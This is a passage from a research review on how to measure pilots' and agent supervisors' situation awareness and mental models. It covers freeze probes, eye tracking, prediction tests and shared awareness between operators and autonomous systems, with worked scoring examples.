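Researchers can reduce the hint by asking what pilots are thinking about instead of for a particular fact. Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler did this in an experiment described by the Flight Safety Foundation, with 18 pilots using automation in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The answers can show whether a pilot is thinking about the flight, but researchers can't score them as right or wrong, and a pilot who is thinking hard about the descent may still be wrong about the mode.

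### Call-outs and eye movements

Many cockpit procedures require one pilot to call out each mode change so that the other hears it. Researchers can count the changes a crew announces and time each announcement. Call-outs are part of normal work, so researchers don't need to interrupt the crew. Pilots can also call out every change in a flight, whereas a researcher can stage only a few surprises.

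A correct call-out shows that someone has read the mode label, but not that either pilot has worked out what the aircraft will do next. A missing call-out is ambiguous too, because a busy pilot may see the change and not announce it. Crews keep track of the autopilot in various ways and may rely little on the mode labels. For example, a pilot may know that the aircraft has reached its altitude from feeling it level off.

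Eye tracking can detect whether a pilot looked at a mode label that nobody announced. But Mumaw and Billman note in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that pilots can look at an indication without becoming aware of what it means, and can be aware of information they have not looked at directly. For the first point they cite a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues, in which 20 experienced pilots flew a one-hour flight in a full-mission 747-400 simulator. The study combined eye tracking with records of the pilots' actions and tests of their understanding of the automation. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode labels. They often missed automatic mode changes, and in some cases they looked at a new label without understanding its implications for the aircraft.

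Gaze data alone could not have distinguished these last cases from successful monitoring. If a pilot looks at a label but fails to act on it, the problem is probably understanding, and better training or a clearer label may help. Making the label more conspicuous is more promising when the pilot never looks at it. Eye tracking is therefore most useful for explaining a failure that another measure has already established.

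It is also difficult to say where a pilot should look. In the simulator study *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, by Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, pilots who completed the challenges successfully seemed to shift their attention between the primary flight display and the navigation display to suit each challenge. If good monitoring depends on the situation, scoring pilots against one fixed pattern of eye movements could penalise those who adapt best.

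### What a probe might have caught at Bangalore

In 1990, an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot had put the aircraft into open descent mode without realising it. In that mode, the engines go to idle, and the system controls speed by raising or lowering the nose and ignores any altitude limits programmed for the approach. To keep its speed without power, the aircraft had to descend much too fast. The crew discovered what had happened about ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

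Pilots could enter open descent in at least three ways, one of them indirect. If the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude, selecting a lower altitude triggered the mode. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was that close, so he or she expected no mode change and did not watch for one. This is plausible, but it is still inferred from what the aircraft and crew did.

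A researcher who staged the same sequence in a simulator could pause it after the mode change and ask:

| Knowledge | Probe | Correct answer | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Which descent mode is active? | Open descent | The pilot missed the change |
| Understanding | Is the system controlling speed with engine thrust or with the nose? | With the nose | The pilot missed the change or does not know how the mode works |
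| Projection | If nobody intervenes, will the aircraft stay on the approach path or go below it? | Below it | The pilot does not foresee the danger |

These probes would probably have exposed the pilot's mistaken belief if the displays were hidden. Naming the mode would not be enough to pass, since a pilot might remember the label "open descent" without realising that the engines would stay at idle. However, the probes would have to come after the mode change and before the crew noticed the danger, and random pauses might easily miss that interval.

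With the displays visible, the first question might well have prompted the crew to check the label, discover the error and add power. The simulated aircraft would then have avoided the crash, and the researcher would have recorded a correct answer from a crew that had not noticed the error until asked.

The crash of Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013 shows why the second and third probes matter. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, cites it as an example of a computer doing what it was programmed to do, which is not necessarily what its users expect. The autothrottle had entered a mode called hold, in which it no longer controlled airspeed, and the crew did not notice the change. A pilot who had seen the mode label would still have needed to know that the system would not add power as the aircraft slowed. The most useful probe would have been to ask the crew whether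 the autothrottle would respond if the speed fell below its target.

### Staging the event before asking about it

The takeoff test shows that a direct question can change the result. Only four of the 20 pilots said without prompting that they would disconnect the autothrottle. When the researchers asked the others directly, three more realised that they had left it out. A study that began with the direct question could have counted seven pilots as knowing what to do instead of four. One of the original four could not explain the step and thought of it as standard procedure.

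A researcher can preserve this difference by letting a staged event run undisturbed until the pilot reacts or a preset limit is reached. The researcher then starts with open questions, such as "What is the aircraft doing, and why?", and leaves specific ones, such as "Is the autothrottle controlling your speed?", until later because they direct the pilot's attention to the problem. The researcher can ask the ordinary probe questions in separate runs without a staged failure, so that pilots do not learn to treat a question as a warning.

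Staged events require more participants than probes. After the first surprise, pilots are likely to watch the mode labels more closely, so each person may provide only one clean result. With 20 pilots on each of two displays, 16 detections against 10 would still fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.096). Probes can add many more observations from the same flights, but they cannot test whether pilots will notice a mode change without being asked about it.

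## Finding out how users think the agent works

Probes and staged events test what a person knows at one moment. To predict what an agent will do in an unfamiliar situation, a person also needs a sound mental model of the agent. Someone can follow everything an agent is doing today and still be wrong about how it makes decisions, and the error may stay hidden until a new kind of case comes up.

*[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent, in which a large language model writes code, opens files and runs commands. Programmers often use a list called .gitignore to keep certain files, such as those containing passwords, out of a project's shared history. A user who wrongly believes that the agent cannot read the listed files may let it send confidential data to an outside company.

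A user watching the agent investigate a failed login may have good awareness of its activity but a wrong mental model of how it works. The user can say which file the agent has open and what it is looking for, but predicts that it will not open the password file, and a moment later it does. A colleague who is away at lunch may have a sound mental model, knowing that the agent can read every file in the folder, but no awareness of what it is reading now.

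In *On Looking into the Black Box*, a review of early research on mental models, the engineers William Rouse and Nancy Morris (1985) define these models as the mechanisms by which people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict its future states. They point out that prediction requires both knowing the present state and having a mechanism for working out how it will change. A wrong prediction can therefore come from a poor mental model or from a poor reading of the situation. A freeze probe cannot separate these causes, because it hides the display. To test someone's mental model, researchers should instead describe the situation fully and then ask what the agent will do.

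Users can work with an agent for a long time and still misunderstand how it works. Suppose an agent has always asked permission before deleting a file. It may ask before every deletion, before anything it cannot undo, or only when the user is online. All three rules fit what the user has seen, but they differ on whether the agent will ask before sending an email at night. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows mathematically that an observer who sees only behaviour can rule out an action in a new setting only if the agent would prefer some other action under every internal model that fits the observations. Test cases are therefore most informative where the plausible models give different predictions.

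### Thinking aloud and explaining the agent

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, list eleven ways to elicit users' mental models and give the strengths and weaknesses of most of them. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they work with the agent, and the researcher transcribes the recording and picks out every statement about how the agent works. Participants can instead comment on a replay afterwards, so that talking doesn't disturb the task.

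Transcripts are detailed but take a long time to analyse. According to Rouse and Morris, they also reveal what people are thinking about better than how they think. Air traffic controllers, for example, struggled to describe their "picture" of the traffic, perhaps because it was more like an image than a set of sentences. In a study of process control, what operators said they would do differed from what they did. Rouse and Morris consider verbal reports more useful for forming hypotheses than for testing them.

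With the teach-back method, the participant explains how the agent works, as if teaching someone else. Hoffman and colleagues demonstrate the scoring on a car's cruise control. They break an expert's explanation into ten concepts (such as the car's speed), seven relations and six propositions (such as "Control unit calculates car speed"). The researcher then calculates what percentage of these also appear in the participant's explanation. For example, an explanation that includes four of the six propositions is 67% complete.

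Completeness alone doesn't measure false beliefs. If the same person also makes four false statements, the score is still 67%, although only half of their statements are true. Researchers should report both percentages.

An expert's explanation should concentrate on facts that affect the user's decisions, such as which files the agent can read and when it asks for approval. An account of how a language model calculates its next word could be correct but of little help to someone supervising a coding agent. Rouse and Morris found that in studies of process control and electronics troubleshooting, teaching people the underlying theory consistently failed to improve their performance and sometimes made it worse.

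Some people understand an agent but explain it badly, and others explain it well but don't use what they know. For example, the three pilots who could describe the autothrottle in a debriefing had left it out when asked how to abort a takeoff. Asking participants to find deliberate errors in a written explanation is quicker and demands less fluency. For the coding agent, one error could be the claim that it cannot open files listed in .gitignore. This method only works for misconceptions that the researcher anticipated.

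### Drawing, sorting and rating

Participants can also draw the agent's components and label the arrows between them. A researcher can read each labelled arrow as a proposition, such as "the agent sends file contents to the provider", and score the drawing in the same way as a spoken explanation. Drawings can show any kind of relation, including cause and sequence, but they take time to make. A good drawing does not guarantee good predictions. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study by St-Cyr and Burns in which the adequacy of people's diagrams did not match their performance on a prediction task.

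In a card-sorting task, participants group cards that name parts of the system or ideas about it. The researcher can then count how many pairs of cards the participant and an expert both grouped together or both separated. For a finer measure, participants rate how closely related each pair of concepts is. With n concepts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 concepts need 45 ratings and 20 need 190. A program such as Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network by keeping only the strongest connections. If a participant's network has 12 links, an expert's has 14 and they share 8, the two networks contain 18 different links in total and the overlap is 8/18, or 44%.

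Researchers can learn little about events or processes from similarity judgments. A user may rate "approval" and "terminal" as closely related because the agent needs approval to use the terminal, or because the request for approval appears there. Sorting and rating also depend on the researcher's choice of concepts. Rouse and Morris describe a study in which air traffic controllers thought about "separations" between aircraft rather than their "positions". Cards based on positions would have left out the concept the controllers used. Researchers can reduce this risk by interviewing a few users first and using their terms on the cards.

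### Predicting what the agent will do

In a prediction test, participants see new cases and say what they think the agent will do in each. They don't need to be good at explaining or drawing, and the researcher can score their answers by running the agent. If the agent's behavior varies between runs, each case needs several. Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking participants how confident they are and why they expect that result. Confidence matters because users with a wrong expectation may check what the agent does if they are unsure, but probably won't if they are certain.

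Asking users for their reasons can expose correct predictions that rest on a false belief. If two features usually occur together, a person who relies on the wrong one can predict well until a case has one without the other. The experiment in *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) used ratings to check what participants relied on. Participants predicted an AI system's decisions from the colour of a parchment, its word count and the year it was created. After making all their predictions, they rated how relevant each feature was to the system's decisions.

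Test cases should also cover situations in which the agent fails or reaches its limits. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes a good mental model as including a system's limits and boundary conditions, which routine tasks alone would not test.

### What a score of 80% is worth

Suppose a researcher takes 20 cases from a coding agent's ordinary work. The agent proceeds without asking in 14 of them and stops to ask the user in the other six. Someone who knows only that the agent usually proceeds can score 70% by guessing "proceed" every time.

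A user who scores 80% on the 20 cases has 16 correct answers, only two more than always guessing "proceed" would give. With 0.70 as the chance score, the earlier correction for guessing gives (0.80 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.33, so the user has made a third of the possible improvement over that strategy. Even this improvement could be due to chance in which cases were chosen. If the agent proceeds 70% of the time in general, always guessing "proceed" would score at least 80% on about 24% of such 20-case tests.

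The same 80% can also represent very different knowledge:

| Participant | Correct when the agent proceeds | Correct when it stops to ask | Score on the 20 cases | Expected score with ten cases of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses "proceed" | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 70% | 50% |
| Ana | 14 of 14 | 2 of 6 | 80% | 67% |
| Ben | 10 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 80% | 86% |

Ana has learned little beyond the agent's usual behaviour, while Ben recognises every case in which it will stop. A balanced test would show this difference and include more of the rare cases. With only six rare cases, one answer changes a person's success rate on them by 17 percentage points.

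Ben's higher balanced score doesn't make him the safer supervisor. In four cases he expects the agent to ask, but it goes ahead. If one of those cases involves deleting customer records, he may have left the agent alone, thinking it would wait for him. Ana sometimes assumes the agent is working when it is waiting for an answer. Researchers should therefore report the two success rates separately and consider the consequences of each kind of error.

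Even when the two outcomes are equally common, participants may be able to predict them from a simple clue. If the agent asks in every test case that involves deletion and in no others, participants can get full marks with a rule that may fail elsewhere. The test should include deletions that the agent carries out without asking and other actions that it stops to ask about. Participants should not learn that the outcomes are balanced, or they could adjust their last answers to even up the count. They should also get no feedback until the end, since it would teach them how the agent behaves.

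### When the agent has many options

Scoring predictions only as right or wrong works badly when an agent has many possible actions. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) had 86 people predict an agent's moves in a four-in-a-row game on a 36-square board. A random guess on an empty board has less than a 3% chance of being right. If nearly everyone scores close to zero, the study may miss a real difference between two explanations.

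Their solution is to give partial credit according to the value the agent assigns to each move, so the researcher does not have to decide which moves are similar. If the agent values its chosen square at 0.80 and another at 0.78, a person who predicts the second square has understood much more than one who predicts a square worth 0.05.

This method has two limitations for people who supervise agents. A strong player may score well by choosing good moves, without knowing anything about this particular agent. The method also needs a value for every option, and a language-model agent does not normally provide one when it chooses among files, commands and messages. Researchers can instead group the agent's possible actions by their consequences, such as reading, changing or deleting data, and ask participants to predict the group.

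### Using more than one method

Because the methods can disagree, Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one. They mention a simulated industrial process that people could control well even though their understanding of it was limited or wrong. A user may likewise get good results from an agent through habits that happen to suit its current tasks.

They suggest saving effort by eliciting mental models from only 10 to 12 representative participants. If participants with better mental models also perform better, later studies could measure performance alone. But such a small group cannot establish that link with much confidence. With 12 people, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.83, so there may be no relationship.

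*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. The choice of method depended more on the type of system and the customs of the research community than on any theory of mental models. Some studies evaluated one system, while others examined people's general ideas about a class of systems. A study of what people believe about "AI" in general may not show whether they can predict what a particular coding agent will do.

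### How professionals brief an AI system

Recent studies of language-model agents have mostly described what users believe about the agents without testing whether those beliefs are right. For example, *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) found that software developers tended to treat an agent as a partner when they thought it knew more than they did, and as a tool or junior partner when they considered themselves the experts. The same person may therefore expect different things of one agent on different tasks. Newcomers can start with wrong expectations. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), some users described only the first step of a task, and the agents treated that step as the whole task.

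In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how experienced users delegate long projects. They recruited 16 software engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, all of whom used AI extensively at work. Each participant chose a complex project that would take months and wrote two briefs for it, one for a new human colleague and one for an AI system, spending 20 minutes on each. The order varied between participants. The researchers described the AI as competent, based on the latest models and able to search the internet, write documents and run code. They then interviewed the participants about the differences between the two briefs.

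The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the human colleague, though lengths varied widely. Participants gave colleagues a general direction, which Petridis and colleagues compare to a compass, and gave the AI detailed instructions, which they compare to railway tracks. All 16 specified the AI's outputs in detail. Eight told it which sources to use, and seven set rules for when it had to check in. The researchers traced these differences to four sets of beliefs:

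| | Beliefs about the AI | Beliefs about a human colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | It follows instructions literally and misses the aim behind them | A colleague works out what the project really needs |
| Drive | It keeps going when it should stop and ask | A colleague's effort depends on motivation and a sense of ownership |
| Knowledge | It knows a great deal but needs direction to the right material | A colleague has relevant expertise, which hiring has already checked |
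| Capacity | It can take in almost unlimited material at little cost | A colleague's time and attention are scarce |

One participant expected that an AI told to "use a database" might choose a sophisticated one that was hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simpler. Another assumed an AI would "steamroll right ahead" and required it to report daily on what it had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next.

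The study did not run an agent on any of the briefs, so it could not test whether these beliefs were accurate. The researchers had in mind Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, and Petridis and colleagues expect some of the need for detailed instructions to fade. The participants were technical specialists at one company. They did not pay directly for computing there, which probably encouraged the belief that an AI's time is almost free.

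Written instructions are also indirect evidence of what users believe about the agent. A person who thinks the agent will ask for help nine times out of ten may still add a sentence telling it to ask, because the sentence is quick to write and the tenth case could waste a day. The interviews help explain such choices, but a prediction test would measure the belief more directly. A researcher could show participants an ambiguous brief, ask them whether the agent will seek clarification or carry on, and then run the agent on that brief.

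### Whether the questions create the model

A common objection to all these methods is that they may create a mental model that the participant did not have before. A user who has never wondered whether an agent can read ignored files will still answer the question, perhaps by working it out on the spot. Rouse and Morris compare the problem to the uncertainty principle in physics, suggesting that the more precisely researchers measure a person's current model, the more they disturb its development. They call this a conjecture, but research on learning supports the basic concern. According to Hoffman and colleagues, explaining something improves people's understanding of it and can correct their overestimates of how well they understand it.

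Participants should use the agent first, then make predictions without feedback, and only then explain how it works, so that explaining cannot improve their predictions. To measure the effect of explaining, a researcher can ask a random half of the participants for an explanation before giving everyone the same prediction test. If that half predicts better, explaining has probably changed their mental models of the agent.

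Researchers can also infer what users believe from records of their behaviour, without asking questions. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that records of how people play a game with an AI can reveal their mental models, in addition to what they report. Similarly, a user who moves a password file out of a folder before starting a coding agent there may believe that the agent could read it. But the user may just be following a company rule, so behaviour alone can leave the belief uncertain.

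An answer that a user makes up on the spot may predict what they will do when an unfamiliar case arises, if they will have to reason in the same way then. But it is poor evidence of what they believed when they delegated an earlier task. To check whether users already had a belief, researchers can offer "I have never thought about this" as an answer and repeat some questions in different words a week later. Users who contradict themselves without having used the agent in between probably had no settled belief to report.

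## Measuring whether operator and agent share the same picture

Most probes compare the operator's answer with the truth but not with the agent's information. Suppose the supervisor of an autonomous ship knows about a small boat ahead that the collision-avoidance system has not detected. The supervisor would answer a question about the boat correctly, even though the ship may be about to turn towards it. To find such mismatches, researchers have to test both the operator and the agent on the same facts.

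### What both parties need to know

Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, define shared situation awareness as the degree to which team members have the same awareness of what they all need to know. The definition leaves out anything that only one of them needs. In an F-15E fighter, for example, the pilot and the weapons officer both need to know where the target is, or the weapons may be released at the wrong moment. The pilot also has to know when the weapons have been released, to fly clear of the explosions. If the two shared every other detail of their jobs, they would have to search through those details for the facts that matter.

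For any shared requirement, the operator and agent may both be right, only one may be right, or both may be wrong, with the same wrong answer or different ones. Endsley and Jones consider the same wrong answer the most dangerous outcome, because no disagreement alerts the crew to the error. For example, a crew that agrees on the wrong position may carry on until an alarm warns of a mountain they did not expect.

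### When one party is a machine

Endsley and Jones hold that awareness exists only in human minds, and Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Team Cognition*, note that researchers disagree about whether the term applies to autonomous systems. A study can leave that question open. It needs only the agent's beliefs, meaning the information on which its software acts. For the ship, the procedure has four steps:

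1. **List the shared requirements.** Both parties need to know where the other vessels are and which of them must give way. Only the system needs the detailed engine settings.
2. **Question the supervisor** with a freeze probe, so that he or she cannot copy the system's belief from the screen.
3. **Extract the system's belief** from its memory or log for the same moment.
4. **Compare both answers with the truth and with each other.** The truth about the traffic has to come from the simulated world, because the system's log repeats the system's errors.

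Reading an agent's belief from its software does not interrupt the task or depend on anyone's memory, but it works only if the software represents the fact in terms comparable to the operator's answer. For example, the system may store a predicted passing distance for each vessel, while the supervisor answers "dangerous" or "safe". The researcher then has to choose what distance counts as dangerous, and this choice can create or remove a disagreement. Better options are to use the distance at which the system takes action or to ask the supervisor for a distance.

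Uncertainty causes a similar problem. If the system gives a 55% probability that a ferry will give way, recording its answer as "yes" makes it look the same as a "yes" from a supervisor who is sure. The system may also have no way to represent a fact, such as that a trawler has fishing nets behind it. If it needs that fact to steer safely, the researcher should count the gap as a failure and report it separately from false beliefs.

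Carraway and colleagues argue that people and machines need a common representation of goals, intent and expected outcomes to communicate. They propose a display that both can use, which breaks a plan into goals, constraints and dependencies. They have not tested it. Such a format would also make it easier to compare the operator's answers with the agent's.

A language-model agent usually has no list of beliefs to read. A researcher can instead save the agent's state and question a copy without affecting the original run. But the copy's answer may depend on the question's wording and may not match the information that determines the agent's next action.

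### Scoring 20 questions

Suppose a researcher asks the ship's supervisor 20 questions, each with one correct answer, and extracts the system's answer to each. The results fall into the five outcomes that Jones and Endsley set out in 2002:

| Outcome | Questions | Would comparing the answers reveal a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 11 | There is none |
| Only the supervisor right | 4 | Yes |
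| Only the system right | 3 | Yes |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1 | No |
| Both wrong, different answers | 1 | Yes |

Four summary figures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Score | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 15/20 (75%) | Whether the system has the same facts |
| System's accuracy | 14/20 (70%) | Whether the supervisor has the same facts |
| Agreement | 12/20 (60%) | That one of the shared answers is wrong |
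| Shared correct knowledge | 11/20 (55%) | Who is wrong on the other nine, and whether they agree |

The supervisor answered 15 of the 20 questions correctly and the system answered 14, so they could both be right on as few as nine questions or as many as 14. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 10.5 questions on average (0.75 × 0.70 × 20). They were both right on 11, which is too close to that average to suggest that either has learned from the other.

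A supervisor who starts copying the system's answers from a display will agree with it more often, including when the system is wrong. Measuring shared correct knowledge avoids this problem, but it treats all nine failures alike, even though the supervisor could correct the system in four of them and a better display could correct the supervisor in three. Researchers should therefore publish all five counts.

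Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, also count awareness as shared only when it is accurate. They tested 17 people at 15 pauses in a military rescue exercise and compared every possible pair. Their formula uses the two people's scores, p₁ and p₂:

similarity = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

The formula gives 0.97 for the ship's totals of 0.75 and 0.70, which looks like near-perfect sharing. Saner and colleagues applied it to each question separately and averaged the results, counting a question as zero if both people scored zero. For the ship's 20 questions, this gives 0.55, the same as the score for shared correct knowledge.

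However, the formula compares two people's accuracy, not their answers. In the rescue exercise, one question could cover several incidents. If one person was right about the first two of four incidents and another about the last two, both scored 0.5 and their similarity was 1, although they had no correct answer in common.

The exercise also accounted for incidents that participants only imagined. Participants first said how many incidents they knew of, and Saner and colleagues reduced their scores if the number was wrong. Someone who reported four incidents when there were three had the rest of the score multiplied by 0.67. An agent can make the same error by detecting a vessel that is not there, and questions about real vessels would never expose it. A count can miss it too, because one imaginary vessel cancels out one overlooked vessel. It is safer to have the operator and the agent each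 list the vessels, and to compare each list with the vessels actually present.

### Knowing what the other party believes

The five counts do not measure whether the supervisor knows what the system believes. In the small-boat case, the supervisor scores as "only the supervisor right" whether or not they know that the system has missed the boat. But a supervisor who knows will probably intervene, while one who assumes that the system has detected the boat may wait for a turn that the system will not make.

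After asking the supervisor whether there is a boat ahead, the researcher asks whether the system has detected one, and scores the second answer against the system's memory. This separates the system errors the supervisor knows about from those the supervisor doesn't. If the supervisor knew of the system's error in only one of the four cases where the supervisor alone was right, the supervisor would probably not correct the other three errors.

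The same test can check the agent's picture of its operator if the agent keeps a record of what the operator knows or intends. The researcher compares that record with the operator's answer. An agent that wrongly records its operator as aware of a hazard may not warn them.

### Two-way transparency

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an extended SAT model in which information also flows from the operator to the agent. The operator and the agent both disclose their goals, reasoning and projections, and the agent also shows its understanding of the operator's task. The operator can correct the agent at any of these three levels. For example, if an agent reports that its plan depends on three constraints, an operator with information the agent lacks can tell it to ignore one of them, and the agent then plans again.

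The paper bases its argument for this extension on research on human teams and experiments with one-way displays, but does not test the extension itself. People may not use a communication channel even when one is available. In a 2003 study by Fong and colleagues, people guiding a robot could question it and it could question them. Most answered its questions, but nobody asked it any. They thought they could infer the robot's state from its performance, and some misunderstood how it worked.

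### Two experiments with a robot that asks questions

Two experiments used a simulated mission in which a robot searched a building while the participant watched the street outside. For the first, *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (Lakhmani, 2019) analysed data from 40 people who each completed four missions of about six minutes. The robot either only displayed information or also occasionally asked participants to explain their actions. Separately, its display showed either only its own goals, reasoning and projections, or also its understanding of the participant's. Each mission had five pauses with ten awareness questions.

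The robot's questions made no detectable difference to awareness (p = 0.99) or to overall workload on the NASA-TLX (p = 0.32). Participants rated the robot that asked questions as more likeable and intelligent, but with that robot they missed slightly more of the 28 events in the street (an average of 1.15, compared with 0.84).

Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory then compared two styles of two-way communication (*Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, 2022). The robot asked whether it had correctly identified people in the street and what they were doing, and participants confirmed or corrected it. The exchange ended there for 15 participants, while for the other 17 the robot then replied that it agreed or disagreed. Everyone completed one mission with light traffic and one with heavy traffic. Each mission paused six times, with eight questions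 at each pause.

Awareness did not differ detectably between the styles. Average scores ranged from 22.8 to 24.6 across the four combinations of style and traffic. In heavy traffic, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in favour of one style to 6 in favour of the other, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The scores are hard to interpret because the report describes two scoring rules. With one point for each correct answer, participants got about half the questions right if wrong answers scored zero, or about three-quarters right if wrong answers lost a point.

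The workload measures conflicted. Overall NASA-TLX ratings were almost the same, at 52 with the robot's reply and 53 without it. But participants who received replies blinked for longer. In heavy traffic, their blinks lasted 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.27 for the other group. Wright and colleagues interpret the longer blinks as a sign of greater mental workload, and suggest that the feedback made people feel more competent, so they did not notice the extra effort. Longer blinks can also be a sign of tiredness. Participants who received replies also took 6 seconds to identify armed people in heavy traffic, compared with 4 seconds for the other group.

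These experiments are weak tests of the extended SAT model. Wright and colleagues had no group with one-way communication, and participants' replies to the robot could not change the mission's outcome. Both studies scored participants' answers against the truth but did not calculate how often person and robot agreed. The closest measure is how well Wright and colleagues' participants judged the robot's assessments. They responded correctly to 64% to 69% of the queries they answered, so they often accepted a wrong assessment, rejected a right one or chose the wrong correction.

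### Whether awareness lies in answers or in interaction

Some researchers reject the idea that matching answers show how aware a team is. Gorman, Cooke and Winner (2006) define team situation awareness as "coordinated perceptions and coordinated actions". Lakhmani summarises the related theory of interactive team cognition, in which a team's thinking takes place in its members' interaction. People with different jobs should know different things, so a team can work well with little shared knowledge if information reaches the right member in time.

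Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues take the whole system of people and equipment as the unit of analysis. *Distributed Situation Awareness* (Salmon, 2008) opens with a quotation that questions cognitive science's usual focus on the individual. On this view, the ship's supervisor and its collision-avoidance system need compatible awareness, but their awareness may differ because they use the same facts for different purposes.

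Gorman, Cooke and Winner measure awareness by giving a team an obstacle, such as a broken communication link, and recording who notices it, who tells whom and whether the team coordinates a response. Stanton and Salmon's group uses transcripts, interviews and task analyses to draw a network of the information in a system, then marks which person or device uses each item and when. Both methods can include a machine without treating it as a mind.

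Researchers who use probes distinguish awareness from information held in a system. A radar can register a boat that nobody has noticed, and a network that includes the boat in the system's knowledge may hide the supervisor's ignorance of it. Endsley and Jones accept that team members come to share awareness by communicating, but they still treat awareness as something each individual has. Fluent communication can also spread an error, as when a crew confidently agrees on the wrong position.

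Probes have the opposite weakness. A supervisor may answer correctly at a pause but have learned the answer too late to act, or may fail a question about something the system would have reported in time. Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues, including Endsley, argue that no single perspective can fully explain situation awareness and that research must integrate the individual, shared and team levels.

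The choice of measure depends on how operator and agent divide the work. If a ship's operator has to approve every turn the agent proposes, what the operator knows at that moment matters most, and probes test it directly. If the agent steers alone and calls for help when necessary, the researcher should test whether the call comes in time and leads to the right action. One way is to make the ship's radar fail, record what the agent reports and how the operator responds, and pause only afterwards to ask what the operator thinks the agent can still detect.

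## Comparing displays when only one of them shows the answer

In many studies of agent displays, one group sees a basic screen and another sees the same screen with extra information. Researchers then compare the two groups' scores on the same probes. This comparison is misleading when the answer to a probe appears only on the richer screen. For example, if only one display for the ship's supervisor marks the most dangerous vessel in red, the group using that display will be better at naming the vessel. Their higher score doesn't prove that they supervise the ship better, because they could get it just by reading the red mark.

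### Three displays for one robot

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, ran into this problem in an early experiment with the supply robot described at the start. Forty-five college students watched an icon of the robot move along a fixed route in six simulated scenarios. They could not steer or correct it, so their only job was to follow what it was doing and answer questions. Each of the three groups had 15 students and a different display:

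- The status display had four icons, for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications. Each icon was green, yellow or red.
- The second display added zones where shelling, radio conditions or terrain would help the robot (green) or endanger it (red).
- The third display also showed the resource levels expected at the end of the route, and used opacity to show which zones were uncertain.

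Boyce and colleagues predicted that awareness would rise with each addition. They asked each of eight probes three times per scenario, or 18 times in all. The scores below are the average share of correct options that students chose.

| Probe | Status only | Status and zones | Status, zones and projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green now? | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Which resources fell last? | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
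| Which resource is the least concern? | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| How often have you stopped for questions? | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| When did the status last change? | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| *Average of these five* | *0.75* | *0.77* | *0.74* |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| What type of hazard did the robot last cross? | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Why did the resources fall? | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
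| *Average of these three* | *0.43* | *0.84* | *0.83* |
| *Average of all eight* | *0.63* | *0.80* | *0.78* |

The groups scored nearly the same on the five probes that everyone could answer. The hazard zones seem to help a great deal only when all eight probes are counted. The last three account for 92% of the gap between the first two groups, and the status-only group could not answer them because it had no way to see the zones.

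How large the benefit appears therefore depends on how many such probes a researcher includes. Three more hazard probes with the same scores would have widened the gap between the first two groups from 0.17 to 0.24, even if neither display changed.

The probes also didn't test the projections added in the third display, because none of the eight was about the future. The similar scores of the second and third groups therefore cannot show whether projections help.

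### How the researchers handled the unfair probes

For a student without the zones, the correct answer to a hazard probe would have been "I don't know". After an initial analysis, Boyce and colleagues decided that this was unfair to the status-only group and left out the three hazard probes when comparing all three groups.

They had good reason to drop the rule. Counting both "I don't know" and the name of the hazard as correct combines two kinds of knowledge in one score: a student's understanding of the display's limits and their knowledge of the robot's surroundings.

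The status-only scores for these probes may still reflect the rule. They varied far more between students than the other groups' scores did. Status-only students who did well on the probe about the last hazard tended to do worse on the probe about green resources (correlation −0.58), whereas in the second group the correlation was 0.89. This is the pattern to expect if some status-only students often chose "I don't know" and it counted as correct only on the hazard probes. In that case, the average of 0.43 is a poor measure of what they knew.

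Boyce and colleagues also removed the probe about stops, because its scores varied much more in some groups than in others. They analysed the remaining four probes jointly, using a multivariate analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ on any weighted combination of several scores. The overall result was significant (p = 0.014), but no two groups differed significantly on any single probe.

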